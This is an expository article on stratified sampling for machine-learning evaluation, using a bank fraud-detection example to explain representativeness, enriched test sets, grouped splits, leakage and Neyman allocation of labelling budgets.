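# Stratified sampling for evaluating machine-learning models: when it makes a test set representative, and when it cannot correct a biased dataset

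## What is a test set for, and what does "representative" mean?

Stratified sampling means dividing data into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and picking cases at random from each one. Survey statisticians developed the method in the early twentieth century so that governments could learn about a whole country from a small part of it. Machine-learning practitioners now use it to build test sets, the labelled cases on which they measure a trained model before deploying it. Under proportional stratified sampling, each stratum makes up the same share of the test set as of the data. An enriched test set deliberately includes a larger share of a rare group, such as fraud cases, than the data does.

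Suppose a bank has trained a model to flag fraudulent payments and will start using it next month. The head of the fraud team wants to know how the model will perform on future payments, and above all what share of the fraud it will catch. The bank cannot measure this yet because those payments have not happened. But it has a database of last year's payments, each labeled fraudulent or legitimate, so it can set some of them aside, run the model on them and count the mistakes.

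The deployment population is all the payments the model will process in use, in the proportions in which they will occur. The source data is the bank's database, and the test set is the payments the bank draws from it. The deployment population depends on the model's intended use. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (Camacho, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to improve its own practice. Two groups of patients from that hospital may be enough to validate its model, but they would be far too narrow for a model meant for everyone.

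### Two gaps

A test result can miss the truth because the test set differs from the source data, or because the source data differ from the deployment population. The differences add up:

test result − deployment performance = (test result − source-data performance) + (source-data performance − deployment performance)

Suppose a model would catch 80% of all the fraudulent payments in a database, but its recall (the share of fraud it catches) is 83% on a test set that happens to contain slightly easy cases. Suppose also that the database holds only card payments, while next year half the fraud will come through a new instant-transfer service, where the model catches 40%. Recall in deployment will then be 60%. The test result is 23 points too high, 3 of them from the draw of the test set and 20 from the database. A larger or better-designed test set can reduce only the 3-point gap between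 the test set and the database, because the database contains no instant transfers to sample.

A practitioner usually starts with one dataset and splits it into a training part and a test part. Camacho points out that the test part is then independent only of what happens after the split, because whatever shaped the data beforehand shaped both parts. Genomic models built and tested mainly on people of European ancestry are the standard example. Both the training and test data largely leave out everyone else, so the score is too high. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, make a related point about vocabulary. They note that the parts of a random split, which people expect to be "representative", are representative only of the original dataset.

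The damage can be large even if fraud itself works as before. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, note that a model whose errors are concentrated in certain kinds of cases will do much worse in deployment than in testing if those cases are more common in deployment. They also describe the problem of selective labels, where an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are known. A lender, for example, learns whether borrowers repay only if it approved their loans.

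### Measuring the model, and two ways to be wrong

Here is an invented test set of 100,000 payments, drawn in the proportions of the bank's database.

| | Model flags it | Model lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Legitimate | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,158 | 98,842 | 100,000 |

Prevalence, the share of payments that are fraudulent, is 200 in 100,000, or 0.2%. Recall is 160 out of 200, or 80%. The false-positive rate, the share of legitimate payments that the model wrongly flags, is 998 out of 99,800, or 1%. Precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 160 out of 1,158, or about 14%, so roughly six of every seven flagged payments are legitimate. Accuracy is close to useless here because the model gets 98.96% of payments right, while a model that flagged nothing would get 99.8%.

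Recall uses only the fraudulent row of the table, and the false-positive rate uses only the legitimate row. Precision uses both, so it changes with prevalence. If the number of frauds doubled, the same model's precision would rise to about 24%.

The simplest way to draw such a test set is simple random sampling, which gives every payment in the database the same chance of selection, so the number of frauds varies by chance. Any random sample has sampling error, the chance difference between its result and the result on the data it came from. For recall, this error is typically about √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true recall and n is the number of frauds in the test set. If p is 80% and there are 200 frauds, the error is 2.8 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 5.5 points either way. Four times as many frauds would halve the margin. The 99,800 legitimate payments don't enter this calculation,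 so a huge test set can still give an imprecise estimate of recall. Camacho showed this effect in a small simulation that scored a classifier on ten test sets of 1,000 cases each. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. With 30% of cases in the rarer class, the score stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. With 1%, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.89.

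Selection bias, unlike sampling error, is a systematic difference between the source data and the deployment population that comes from how cases got into the data. Collecting more data in the same way does not reduce it. *Sample representation in the social sciences* (Zhao, 2020) describes the textbook example, the *Literary Digest* poll before the 1936 US presidential election. The magazine collected 2.4 million replies, enough to make sampling error negligible, and forecast 57% of the vote for Alfred Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 62%. Historians still dispute whether the mailing lists or the people who never replied contributed more to the error.

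Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, reproduced the effect under controlled conditions. They used a collection of conversations with language models in which users had scored every response for satisfaction, so the true averages were known. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, and analysed them as if they were purely random. The bias was moderate, about what a typical online opt-in survey panel shows, and it persisted as the samples grew. The 95% intervals contained the true value much less often than 95% of the time. They quote the statistician Xiao-Li Meng: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." They could see the error only because they had a score for every response, whereas a bank with a skewed database has no complete set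 of true values to check against.

### Several meanings of one word

People who worry about this usually ask for a "representative" test set, but the word is a poor guide because it has several meanings. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller catalogued how writers used it in four papers published in 1979 and 1980. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) lists six uses from those papers. Some writers use the word as praise, without argument. Others mean that nothing steered the selection, that the sample is a miniature of the population, that its members are typical, or that it covers the population's full variety. The sixth use, which Kruskal and Mosteller recommended, is as a placeholder that the writer makes precise by describing exactly how the sampling was done.

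Most people probably take "representative" to mean that a sample is a miniature of the population. Chasalow and Levy trace this idea to the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær, who in the 1890s compared a sample to a small barrel with the same contents as a large one. An exact miniature is impossible because a sample can match the population on the few characteristics someone has thought to check, but not on every characteristic and combination of characteristics at once. A fraud test set with the right mix of countries and transaction amounts may still have the wrong mix of devices.

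Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard argue that, for AI systems, the important distinction is between a sample that mirrors the population's proportions and one that covers all parts of the population, in whatever proportions. They reviewed 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two 2021 conferences, NeurIPS and ICCV. Coverage was the more common notion, appearing in 61% of the NeurIPS papers and 84% of the ICCV papers, while matching proportions appeared in 14% and 31%. A reader who takes "representative" to mean "in the right proportions" will therefore often be wrong about a dataset.

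They also tried the two ideas on US Census data, training simple models to predict the incomes of Californians. A proportional sample, stratified by age, sex and race, gave a model almost as accurate as one trained on five times as many people (a squared error of 0.7915 against 0.7912). A sample of the same size that overrepresented unusual people gave a higher overall error, 0.8321, but reduced a measure of disparity between predictions for White and Native American people from 0.24 to 0.16. These were training samples, so the results apply to test sets only by analogy. But Native Americans made up 0.9% of the California data, so a proportional test set of 1,000 people would contain about nine of them, too few to measure a model's accuracy for the group reliably.

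A proportional test set is representative in the mirroring sense, and an enriched one in the covering sense. The bank could draw 10,000 payments in proportion and get about 20 frauds. Enriching the set to 2,000 frauds would let it estimate recall with far less uncertainty, but the precision measured on that set would no longer match precision on the bank's actual payments. Either set can represent only what the database contains.

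This confusion persists in recent work. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a study of AI skin-cancer detection, groups the miniature and the covering sample together, though a sample that oversamples small groups doesn't keep the population's proportions and so isn't a miniature. The study also holds that even perfect representativeness in one population "says nothing" about performance in a different one. That seems slightly too strong, since a result can apply to another population under assumptions about how the two are related, though those assumptions have to come from outside the sample.

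### Why the draw has to be random

The case for drawing at random within each stratum goes back to Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). Until then, many statisticians had treated random sampling as roughly equal to purposive selection, in which the researcher deliberately picks units so that the sample matches the population on known characteristics. Neyman's main example was a sample of 29 of Italy's 214 districts, which Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani had chosen to stand in for the 1921 census. The sample matched the country well on the averages of the seven characteristics they had used to select it, but often poorly on others. Neyman argued that purposive selection depends on assumptions about how the quantity under study varies with the matched characteristics, and that nobody can test these without the large enquiry that sampling was supposed to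 avoid. Random draws within strata need no such assumptions. Whatever the population looks like, they support a confidence interval, a range that misses the true value no more often than a rate fixed in advance. Neyman called a method representative if it had this property, so in his usage the word describes how a sample is drawn rather than what it looks like. The strata need not appear in their true proportions, and he showed that disproportionate shares can give a more precise answer.

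Quota sampling keeps the proportions but drops the random draw. An interviewer gets a target, say 200 women and 300 men in a certain age range, and finds the people in whatever way is convenient. George Gallup's early opinion polls used this method. According to *The Accuracy of Measurements*, its failure to predict the 1948 US election helped push survey researchers towards random selection. A quota sample has no known inclusion probability, which is the chance that a given case enters the sample. Brick (2014), in *Ask the Experts*, explains that every unit in a probability sample has a known chance above zero, and that these chances are the basis for any inference to the population.

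The same thing can happen at the bank, even if nobody calls it a quota. An analyst needs 200 frauds and 99,800 legitimate payments, and fills the 200 with the cases that investigators documented best, which are probably the blatant ones. The test set then has exactly the right share of fraud, but if the model catches 95% of these cases, its measured recall is 15 points too high, and no calculation on the test set will reveal the error.

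Purposive selection has also come back in AI benchmarking, where evaluators save money by running a language model on a small, deliberately chosen subset of questions and predicting its full score from other models' results. Kawano and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Zhang and others in which none of these methods consistently beat a random subset when the new model was more accurate than the models used to make the prediction. Neyman's objection to purposive selection applies here, because the methods relied on a relationship that held for the old models but not for the new one.

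Zhao disagrees with him, arguing that a sample is representative if it is balanced on all the relevant features, however it was drawn. A random draw can be unbalanced by chance, and social scientists can rarely carry one out properly. Even the US National Comorbidity Survey, a careful probability sample, was 47.5% male, compared with 49.1% in the reference figures, and its researchers reweighted it. Most of these objections matter little for a test set drawn from a database. A computer can easily draw payments at random, every payment drawn can be included, and stratifying by fraud label keeps the test set's share of fraud close to the database's.

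Zhao's argument is much stronger when applied to the gap between the source data and the deployment population. The bank's database was not drawn at random from next year's payments, so those payments have no inclusion probabilities and Neyman's guarantee does not apply. Any claim that the database represents them must rest on comparing the two and on assumptions about whatever the comparison leaves out. Zhao defends this kind of reasoning, which Neyman distrusted.

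## What does a proportional stratified split guarantee?

Neyman's guarantee does hold between the bank's database and a test set drawn from it at random. Stratifying in proportion makes estimates from that test set more precise, though usually by less than people expect.

### Making the split

To hold out 20% of a payments database, an analyst first chooses the variable that defines the strata, usually the label. If the label is fraud, the analyst randomly selects 20% of the fraudulent payments and 20% of the legitimate ones for the test set and leaves the rest for training. Both sets then have the same share of fraud as the database, apart from rounding. The analyst can also stratify by label and country together, with one stratum for each combination, but when the strata get too small, rounding distorts the proportions.

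In stratified cross-validation with five folds, the analyst deals each pile into five equal parts and builds each fold from one part of every pile. The analyst trains a model on four folds, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been the test set once, so each payment gets one prediction from a model that did not train on it. The result describes the training procedure more than any single model, since it comes from five slightly different ones. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) note in *Model validation in machine learning* that a class needs at least as many cases as there are folds, or some fold will have none. They also note that averaging a metric over folds can give a different answer from pooling all the predictions and computing it once. For recall, the two agree when every fold has the same number of frauds, which stratifying ensures up to rounding.

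### Which part of the error it removes

Let Wₖ be the share of the database in stratum k, pₖ the model's accuracy on all the cases in that stratum, and p̂ₖ its accuracy on the nₖ test cases drawn from it. The stratified estimate of overall accuracy adds up the stratum results, each multiplied by its share:

p̂ = Σ Wₖ p̂ₖ

Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, apply the standard survey formula for the variance of this estimate. For large strata it is

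Var(p̂) = Σ Wₖ² pₖ(1 − pₖ) / nₖ

Under proportional sampling, nₖ is Wₖ times the total test size n. One Wₖ cancels and the variance becomes Σ Wₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / n. The weights also drop out of the estimate itself, which is now just the fraction of test cases the model got right. (An enriched test set needs the weights.)

A simple random sample of the same size has variance p(1 − p) / n, where p is the overall accuracy. The numerator splits into two parts:

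p(1 − p) = Σ Wₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) + Σ Wₖ(pₖ − p)²

The first sum is the variation within strata, which depends on which frauds and which legitimate payments happen to be drawn. The second is the variation between strata, which comes from drawing too many or too few cases from a stratum where the model does unusually well or badly. Proportional stratification fixes each stratum's share of the test set, so it removes the second sum and leaves the first unchanged.

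Kumar and Raj describe the two extremes. If a model is right about everything in one stratum and wrong about everything in the other, all the variation is between strata, and one labelled case from each is enough to find the exact accuracy. If the model is equally accurate in every stratum, the second sum is zero and stratifying does not make the estimate more precise.

The bank's model is close to the second extreme. It is right on 99% of legitimate payments and 80% of frauds, but only 0.2% of the payments in the database are frauds. The variance within strata is 0.01020 and the variance between them is 0.00007, so stratifying by label reduces the variance of measured accuracy by 0.7%. If half the payments were frauds, the reduction would be about 10%.

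Strata don't have to be based on labels. Kumar and Raj considered a large pool of unlabelled cases, so they grouped the cases by the classifier's confidence, since a classifier is usually right more often when it is confident. On a collection of about 700,000 text documents, reaching an average estimation error of one percentage point took 284 labels with simple random sampling and 218 with proportional stratification into ten groups, a saving of 23%. On two other datasets the savings were about 12.5% and 16%. The benefit depended heavily on how they drew the boundaries between strata. On the large text collection, the best method cut the variance by 40–45% in some cases and the worst by only about 10%. Unequal allocation saved more labels than proportional allocation on all three datasets.

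### The public credit-card data

The best-known public fraud dataset (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015) contains 284,807 card payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, of which 492 (0.17%) were fraudulent.

A simple random 20% test set would contain about 98 frauds, and in 95% of draws the number would fall between 81 and 116. A stratified one always contains 98. If the model's true recall is 80%, the 95% margin of error is 7.9 points either way with 98 frauds, 8.7 with 81 and 7.3 with 116. Stratifying therefore changes the margin by less than a point compared with either of those draws. Halving the margin would take about 390 frauds, which would leave only about 100 for training.

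Five-fold stratified cross-validation puts 98 or 99 frauds in each fold and tests the training procedure on all 492. If the errors were independent, this would reduce the margin of error to about 3.5 points. Unstratified folds would give nearly the same improvement, because it comes from testing on five times as many frauds.

Fixing the number of examples of a class in the test set helps more when that number is small. When a test set is a small part of a large database and has 98 frauds on average, leaving the number to chance raises the variance of measured recall by about 1%. The increase is about 13% with an average of ten frauds and about 30% with an average of three. When the average is three, one random draw in twenty has no frauds, so the analyst can't measure recall.

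### Small datasets and recent measurements

Baygin and colleagues illustrate the problem with small datasets using an invented one of 120 cases, 20 of them positive. A 15% test set has 18 cases and, on average, three positives, so one extra miss lowers measured recall by 33 points. About 15% of random draws would contain one positive or none. A model tested on a draw with one positive can score 94.4% (17 out of 18), but a single positive is almost no evidence of its ability to find positives. A stratified draw always has three positives, which rules out the worst draws, but measured recall still depends on only three cases.

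Their example also includes a comparison that is easy to misread. Across 20 unstratified test sets of 18 cases, accuracy has a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Across 20 repetitions of stratified five-fold cross-validation, it is 1.2 points. Most of that drop can't be due to stratification, because five-fold cross-validation tests every case once per repetition, so it always scores all 20 positives whether or not the folds are stratified. (The figures are teaching values anyway, not measurements.)

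Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, made the cleaner comparison by changing only the stratification. They trained four image classifiers to detect cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using 400 images for training and 100 for testing, and repeated the experiment with 100 different samples. For accuracy and two metrics that evaluate predicted probabilities, the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood, they divided the variance of the unstratified score by that of the stratified score. A ratio above 1 means that stratifying reduced the variance.

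| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| WideResNet101_2 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.99 | 34.8 | 47.6 |

For the first three models, stratifying made no detectable difference on any metric. The ratios below 1 are probably noise, since all the 95% intervals include 1. The fourth model, a vision transformer, had barely learned the task. Its average accuracy was 58%, and it often gave nearly the same answer for every image. Such a model does well on one class and badly on the other, so its score depends on the mix of classes in the test set. That mix varies by about five percentage points in random draws of 100 images. Stratifying removed nearly all of the variation in the model's Brier score and negative log-likelihood, and about half of the variation in its accuracy.

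The two classes in this dataset are equally common, so the experiment doesn't cover rare classes such as fraud. It does show that the benefit depends on the model as well as the data, and an analyst may not know in advance whether the model has learned anything. Eve and colleagues recommend stratifying every classification split because it takes almost no extra work, but they found that repeated splitting helped the three working models much more. Averaging over 20 stratified splits helped as much as using a test set five to nine times larger.

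Tan and Grellois (2026), in *Enhancing Automated Machine Learning via Homogeneous Train–Test Splitting Methods*, compared ways of splitting 15 public datasets of between 150 and 253,680 cases. Random and stratified splits gave similar average accuracy, at 86.4% and 87.0%, and the higher score isn't necessarily the more accurate estimate of performance. The training and test sets were also about equally alike under both methods. On a scale where 100% means no difference is detectable across all features together, random splits averaged 78.9% and stratified splits 80.2%.

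Three stratified splits scored below 30%, and Tan and Grellois conclude that stratifying by class can introduce an imbalance in the other features. Chance seems enough to explain these scores. By their scoring formula, the scores correspond to differences 1.2 to 1.7 standard deviations larger than the average for reshuffled data, and we would expect a few of those among 15 datasets. Stratifying by label fixes the share of each label and leaves everything else to chance. If the mix of countries or payment types matters to the bank, the analyst has to stratify by those too.

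For a measure that uses only one class, such as recall, the gain from stratifying is large when the test set has a handful of cases from that class and negligible when it has hundreds. For a measure that uses every case, such as accuracy, the gain hardly depends on the size of the test set. It is large when the model performs very differently across strata that each make up a sizeable share of the data, and negligible when the model does about equally well in all strata or when one stratum holds nearly all the data.

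### The same customer on both sides

The formulas above treat payments as independent, but payments come in clusters. A thief with a stolen card number may use it five times in an hour. An 80/20 split that assigns payments at random will put some of the five in the training data and some in the test set about two times in three, even if it is stratified by label. The model may then catch the test payments because its training data included near-identical ones, with the same merchant and similar amounts. Next month's thieves will use other cards, so the measured recall is too high. Camacho warns that stratifying by class is not enough when observations depend on one another, and advises keeping all repeated measurements in the same part of the split.

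Clusters also reduce the amount of evidence. Baygin and colleagues give an approximation for the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative:

effective size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of cases, m is the average number per group, and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. In their example, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, with a correlation of 0.6, provide about as much information as 48 independent segments. If the 98 frauds in a test set averaged four per card, and whether the model catches one fraud had a correlation of 0.5 with whether it catches another on the same card, they would provide about as much information as 39 independent frauds. The margin of error on recall would be 12.5 percentage points instead of 8.

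Analysts can also create the duplicates themselves. Because fraud is so rare, many researchers oversample it, often with SMOTE, which generates artificial frauds that lie between real ones. If they do this before splitting the data, artificial frauds derived from a test case can end up in the training set. Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, found this mistake, or signs of it, in several published studies that used the credit-card dataset. To show how much it can inflate results, they made it deliberately with a very simple neural network and got a recall of 99.9%. A stratified split of such data would still look correct, because the training and test sets would have the same share of fraud. Splitting first and oversampling only the training set avoids the problem.

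Grouped splitting deals with the customer problem by assigning each payment to a group, such as its card or customer, and drawing whole groups at random, so all the payments in a group go to the same side. The analyst also needs to remove near-duplicates or put them in the same group as their originals before splitting. Software can combine grouping with stratification by distributing whole groups so that the share of fraud stays as even as possible, but an exact match may be impossible. For example, if one customer accounts for 30 frauds, all 30 have to go in the same fold. Baygin and colleagues say that grouping should take priority, because a perfectly balanced fold is still invalid if the same person appears in both training and testing.

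The right grouping depends on what will be new when the model is used. A hospital that wants to diagnose new patients should hold out whole patients. The choice is less clear for the bank, because most of next month's payments will come from customers it already knows, so holding out whole customers might make the test harder than the real task. Grouping by fraud incident is probably closer to what the bank needs, perhaps combined with testing on payments made after those used for training.

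Researchers who use the public credit-card data don't have this choice. Its publishers replaced most of the original fields with anonymous numerical components, and *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud* (2019) notes that this makes it impossible to connect payments to a particular user. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the 492 frauds came from the same cards, so the 8-point margin for a 20% test set is best treated as a minimum. The survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) describes a payment provider's private records, which do have a unique identifier for every cardholder and merchant.

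## Why put more rare cases in a test set than occur in real life?

Stratifying in proportion fixes the share of fraud in a test set, but the estimate of recall depends on the number of frauds. The usual formula for the margin of error, solved for that number, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the recall and d is the margin the bank will accept. If recall is about 80% and the bank wants to know it to within 5 points, it needs 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 frauds. Suppose 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. A proportional test set then has to contain about 246,000 payments, nearly all of them legitimate.

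### Choosing how many of each

If the bank already knows which payments were fraudulent, it can draw 246 frauds at random and decide separately how many legitimate payments to add. To measure a false-positive rate of about 1% to within half a point, it needs about 1,520 legitimate payments. The bank can then estimate both recall and the false-positive rate within the margins it wanted, using an enriched test set of fewer than 1,800 payments. But frauds make up 14% of this test set and 0.1% of the database, so the bank has to recalculate precision and accuracy for the real-life fraud rate before using them.

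Enrichment saves little if the model runs in a millisecond and every payment already has a label. The bank can test on everything it held out, and only has to decide how many frauds to keep out of training. The saving is large when each test case costs money, for instance when a large language model reads the whole customer history or an analyst reviews every answer.

The same reasoning applies to small groups of people. In the California census data, where 0.9% of people were Native American, a random test set would need about 27,000 people to include 246 Native Americans. Comparisons between groups are even less precise in a random sample. Suppose a model's approval rates are near 50% for two groups, one of which makes up 0.9% of the population. A proportional sample of 1,000 people has 9 from the small group, and the standard error of the difference in approval rates (its typical chance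 error) is about 17 points. With 500 people from each group, it is about 3 points.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits with this equal split. They trained 1,650 small classifiers that varied in how differently they treated two groups, then trained neural networks to estimate each classifier's gap from between 4 and 100 queries. For networks with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Showing the networks the classifier's internal layers usually cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The experiment is evidence that the number of queries matters, but it didn't include an unequal split, so the case for splitting queries equally rests on the arithmetic.

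### Copies and synthetic cases

Enrichment means drawing more real cases, because copying cases already in the test set adds no evidence. If an analyst includes each of 98 frauds ten times to make 980, measured recall stays the same, but the formula for the margin of error gives 2.5 points instead of 7.9. The smaller margin is wrong because the formula applies only to independent cases, and ten copies of a payment always give the same result. The calculation for clustered data gives 980 cases in groups of ten with a correlation of 1 an effective sample size of 98.

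Synthetic frauds, such as those SMOTE generates, are payments nobody made, and the analyst only assumes that they would be fraudulent. Testing on them could overstate or understate the share of real fraud the model catches, depending on where the artificial points fall. Oversampling is still useful in training, where it makes mistakes on frauds count for more.

### When nobody has labelled the payments

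Often the bank doesn't know which of last week's payments were fraudulent, so it can't simply draw 246 frauds. Someone has to investigate the payments one by one, and the bank can pay for only so many investigations.

Social media platforms have the same difficulty with harmful posts. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that this should mean precision and recall. Precision is easy to estimate, since a platform can check a random sample of the posts it removed. For recall it needs the number of harmful posts it missed, which are scattered among everything still visible. They calculated how many randomly drawn posts people would have to label to estimate the share of harmful ones to within 20% of its true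 value, with 95% confidence:

| Share of visible posts that are harmful | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 865 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,508 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95,941 |

Each of these samples would contain roughly 90 harmful posts. Nearly all the money goes on finding them.

Evaluators can build strata from a model's score, as Kumar and Raj did, because they know the score for every case before anyone labels it. A bank, for example, can separate the payments its model flagged from those it let through, or divide the range of scores into ten bins. People then label a random sample from each stratum, and the evaluator weights each stratum's result by its share of all the cases. As Wei and colleagues point out, a poor scoring model makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people supply the labels.

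### Neyman allocation

The evaluator still has to decide how to divide the labels among the strata. Suppose the bank wants to estimate prevalence. The variance formula for stratified accuracy carries over, with pₖ now the fraud rate in stratum k:

Var = Σ Wₖ² σₖ² / nₖ, where σₖ = √(pₖ(1 − pₖ))

The spread σₖ is zero in a stratum where the payments are all fraudulent or all legitimate, and it is highest, at 0.5, where half are fraudulent.

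Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019), in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, describe the best division one label at a time. An extra label in stratum k lowers the variance by

Wₖ² σₖ² / (nₖ(nₖ + 1))

so the bank should put each new label where this reduction is largest. The reduction shrinks as a stratum fills up. If the bank keeps following the rule, the reductions even out, which happens when Wₖσₖ / nₖ is about the same in every stratum. Each stratum's number of labels is then proportional to its size times its spread:

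nₖ = n × Wₖσₖ / Σ Wⱼσⱼ

This is Neyman allocation, which gives the estimate a variance of (Σ Wₖσₖ)² / n. When the standard deviations are equal across strata, it is the same as proportional allocation.

Suppose a model flags 10,000 of a month's 1,000,000 payments, and the budget allows 2,000 labels. If 8% of the flagged payments and 0.02% of the other 990,000 are fraudulent, the model caught 800 frauds and missed 198. Prevalence is therefore almost exactly 0.1%, and recall is about 80%.

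| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments (W) | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Fraud rate (p) | 0.08 | 0.0002 |
| Spread (σ) | 0.271 | 0.0141 |
| W × σ | 0.00271 | 0.01400 |
| Labels, proportional | 20 | 1,980 |
| Labels, Neyman | 325 | 1,675 |

The flagged payments are 1% of the total but account for 16% of the sum of W × σ, so they get 16% of the labels. This reduces the standard error of the prevalence estimate from 0.068 percentage points under proportional allocation to 0.037. Proportional allocation is hardly better than simple random sampling, which has a standard error of 0.071, and the bank would need about 6,700 labels to reach 0.037 with it.

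### The frauds the model missed

Those standard errors describe the average over many samples, but the bank has only one. It labels 1,675 of the 990,000 unflagged payments, so each labeled payment represents about 591 unflagged ones. At a fraud rate of 0.02%, the expected number of frauds in the sample is about one-third.

In 72% of samples there are no missed frauds, and the bank estimates recall at 100%. Another 24% contain exactly one, which counts as 591 missed frauds and brings the estimate of recall down to about 58%. The true recall is 80%, and the sample can't give an estimate close to that unless errors in the flagged stratum happen to compensate. The estimate of prevalence is about 0.08% in the first case and about 0.14% in the second.

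The reported confidence interval is also far too narrow. When the sample from a stratum contains no frauds, its estimated spread is zero, so the usual formula adds no uncertainty for that stratum. A safer calculation assumes that if none of n random cases is a fraud, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,675 payments, this allows up to about 1,800 missed frauds, so recall could be as low as 31%.

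If the scores are any good, missed frauds probably cluster just below the model's threshold, so finer strata help. Suppose the 40,000 highest-scoring unflagged payments contain 160 of the 198 missed frauds. Neyman allocation over three strata gives 482 labels to the flagged payments, 449 to these 40,000 and 1,069 to the remaining 950,000. The standard error of prevalence falls again, to 0.025 points, and the bank can expect to find about two missed frauds in the middle stratum, each standing for 89 payments. A fraud in the lowest stratum would still stand for almost 900, and the bank would find one there only about 4% of the time. If thieves discover a method that gets very low scores, a sample like this will probably miss it.

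### Three ways to divide the labels

The bank could also simply split the labels equally, 1,000 to each stratum. Which division is best depends on what it wants to know.

| | Proportional | Equal | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged / unflagged labels | 20 / 1,980 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 325 / 1,675 |
| Standard error of prevalence | 0.068 points | 0.045 points | 0.037 points |
| Standard error of precision | 6.1 points | 0.9 points | 1.5 points |
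| Chance of finding no missed fraud | 67% | 82% | 72% |

Equal allocation is best for estimating precision, which depends only on flagged payments, and it suits comparisons between strata. Neyman allocation is best for the one overall figure it targets, which here is prevalence. Applying the same derivation to recall puts only about 90 labels in the flagged stratum, because an error in the number of missed frauds affects recall about four times as much as the same error in the number of caught frauds. Proportional allocation is poor for estimating anything that involves flagged payments, but it requires no guesses.

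Neyman allocation requires guessing the spreads, since they depend on the fraud rates the bank is trying to find out. For this reason, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider it generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models and use proportional allocation instead. The common remedy is to label a few cases in every stratum as a pilot, estimate the spreads from them, and then allocate the rest of the budget. Yu and colleagues proved that the extra variance from not knowing the spreads shrinks roughly with the square of the budget, while the variance itself shrinks only in proportion to the budget, so with enough labels the extra variance is almost negligible by comparison.

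With a fraud rate of 0.02%, the bank's 2,000 labels are far from enough. Suppose it starts with 200 labels in each stratum. The 200 unflagged payments will contain no fraud 96% of the time, so their estimated spread will be zero and all 1,600 remaining labels will go to the flagged stratum. The resulting split of 1,800 flagged and 200 unflagged payments has a standard error of 0.099 points, worse than simple random sampling. Wei and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative to each stratum's pilot before estimating its spread. All 1,600 labels would then go to the unflagged stratum, giving a standard error of 0.038 points, almost the same as the ideal split. A somewhat wrong split raises the standard error only slightly, as long as the large stratum gets enough labels.

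### How many labels score strata save

Score strata can save a lot of labels even without Neyman allocation. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a language model that picks out paragraphs about topics such as wages from a central bank's notes on its talks with firms. In the paper's simulation, random samples of 600 paragraphs and samples of 60 from each of ten score strata both gave nearly the right recall on average. The spread of the estimates was 0.034 with random sampling and 0.014 with the strata, so random sampling would need about six times as many labels to match the strata. The true labels in the simulation came from rates estimated by spot checks, so these results depend on those rates being about right.

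Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough earlier test of the idea in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. They estimated the accuracy of CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text, on many image tasks. They divided each dataset into ten strata by how likely the model was to be right, based on its own confidence or a stronger model's. Stratifying matched the precision of random sampling with about a tenth of the labels on CIFAR-10 (small photos of ten kinds of object) and about a fifth on Stanford Cars. It saved no labels on Dmlab Frames, a set of images from a simulated 3D environment.

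The difference comes from how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On Dmlab Frames, the confidence scores of right and wrong answers mostly overlapped, so every stratum had about the same mix of the two.

Neyman allocation was less dependable and did worse than simple random sampling on some tasks, because Fogliato and colleagues had to derive the spreads from the model's confidence. On Pascal VOC 2007, another photo dataset, it put too few labels in the most confident stratum, where the model was wrong more often than its scores implied. The problem went away when they used the stronger model's scores and calibrated them, which means adjusting them so that, for example, about 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are right. But they calibrated on labels from a random half of each dataset, which an evaluator short of labels doesn't have. They recommend proportional allocation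 within score strata as the default.

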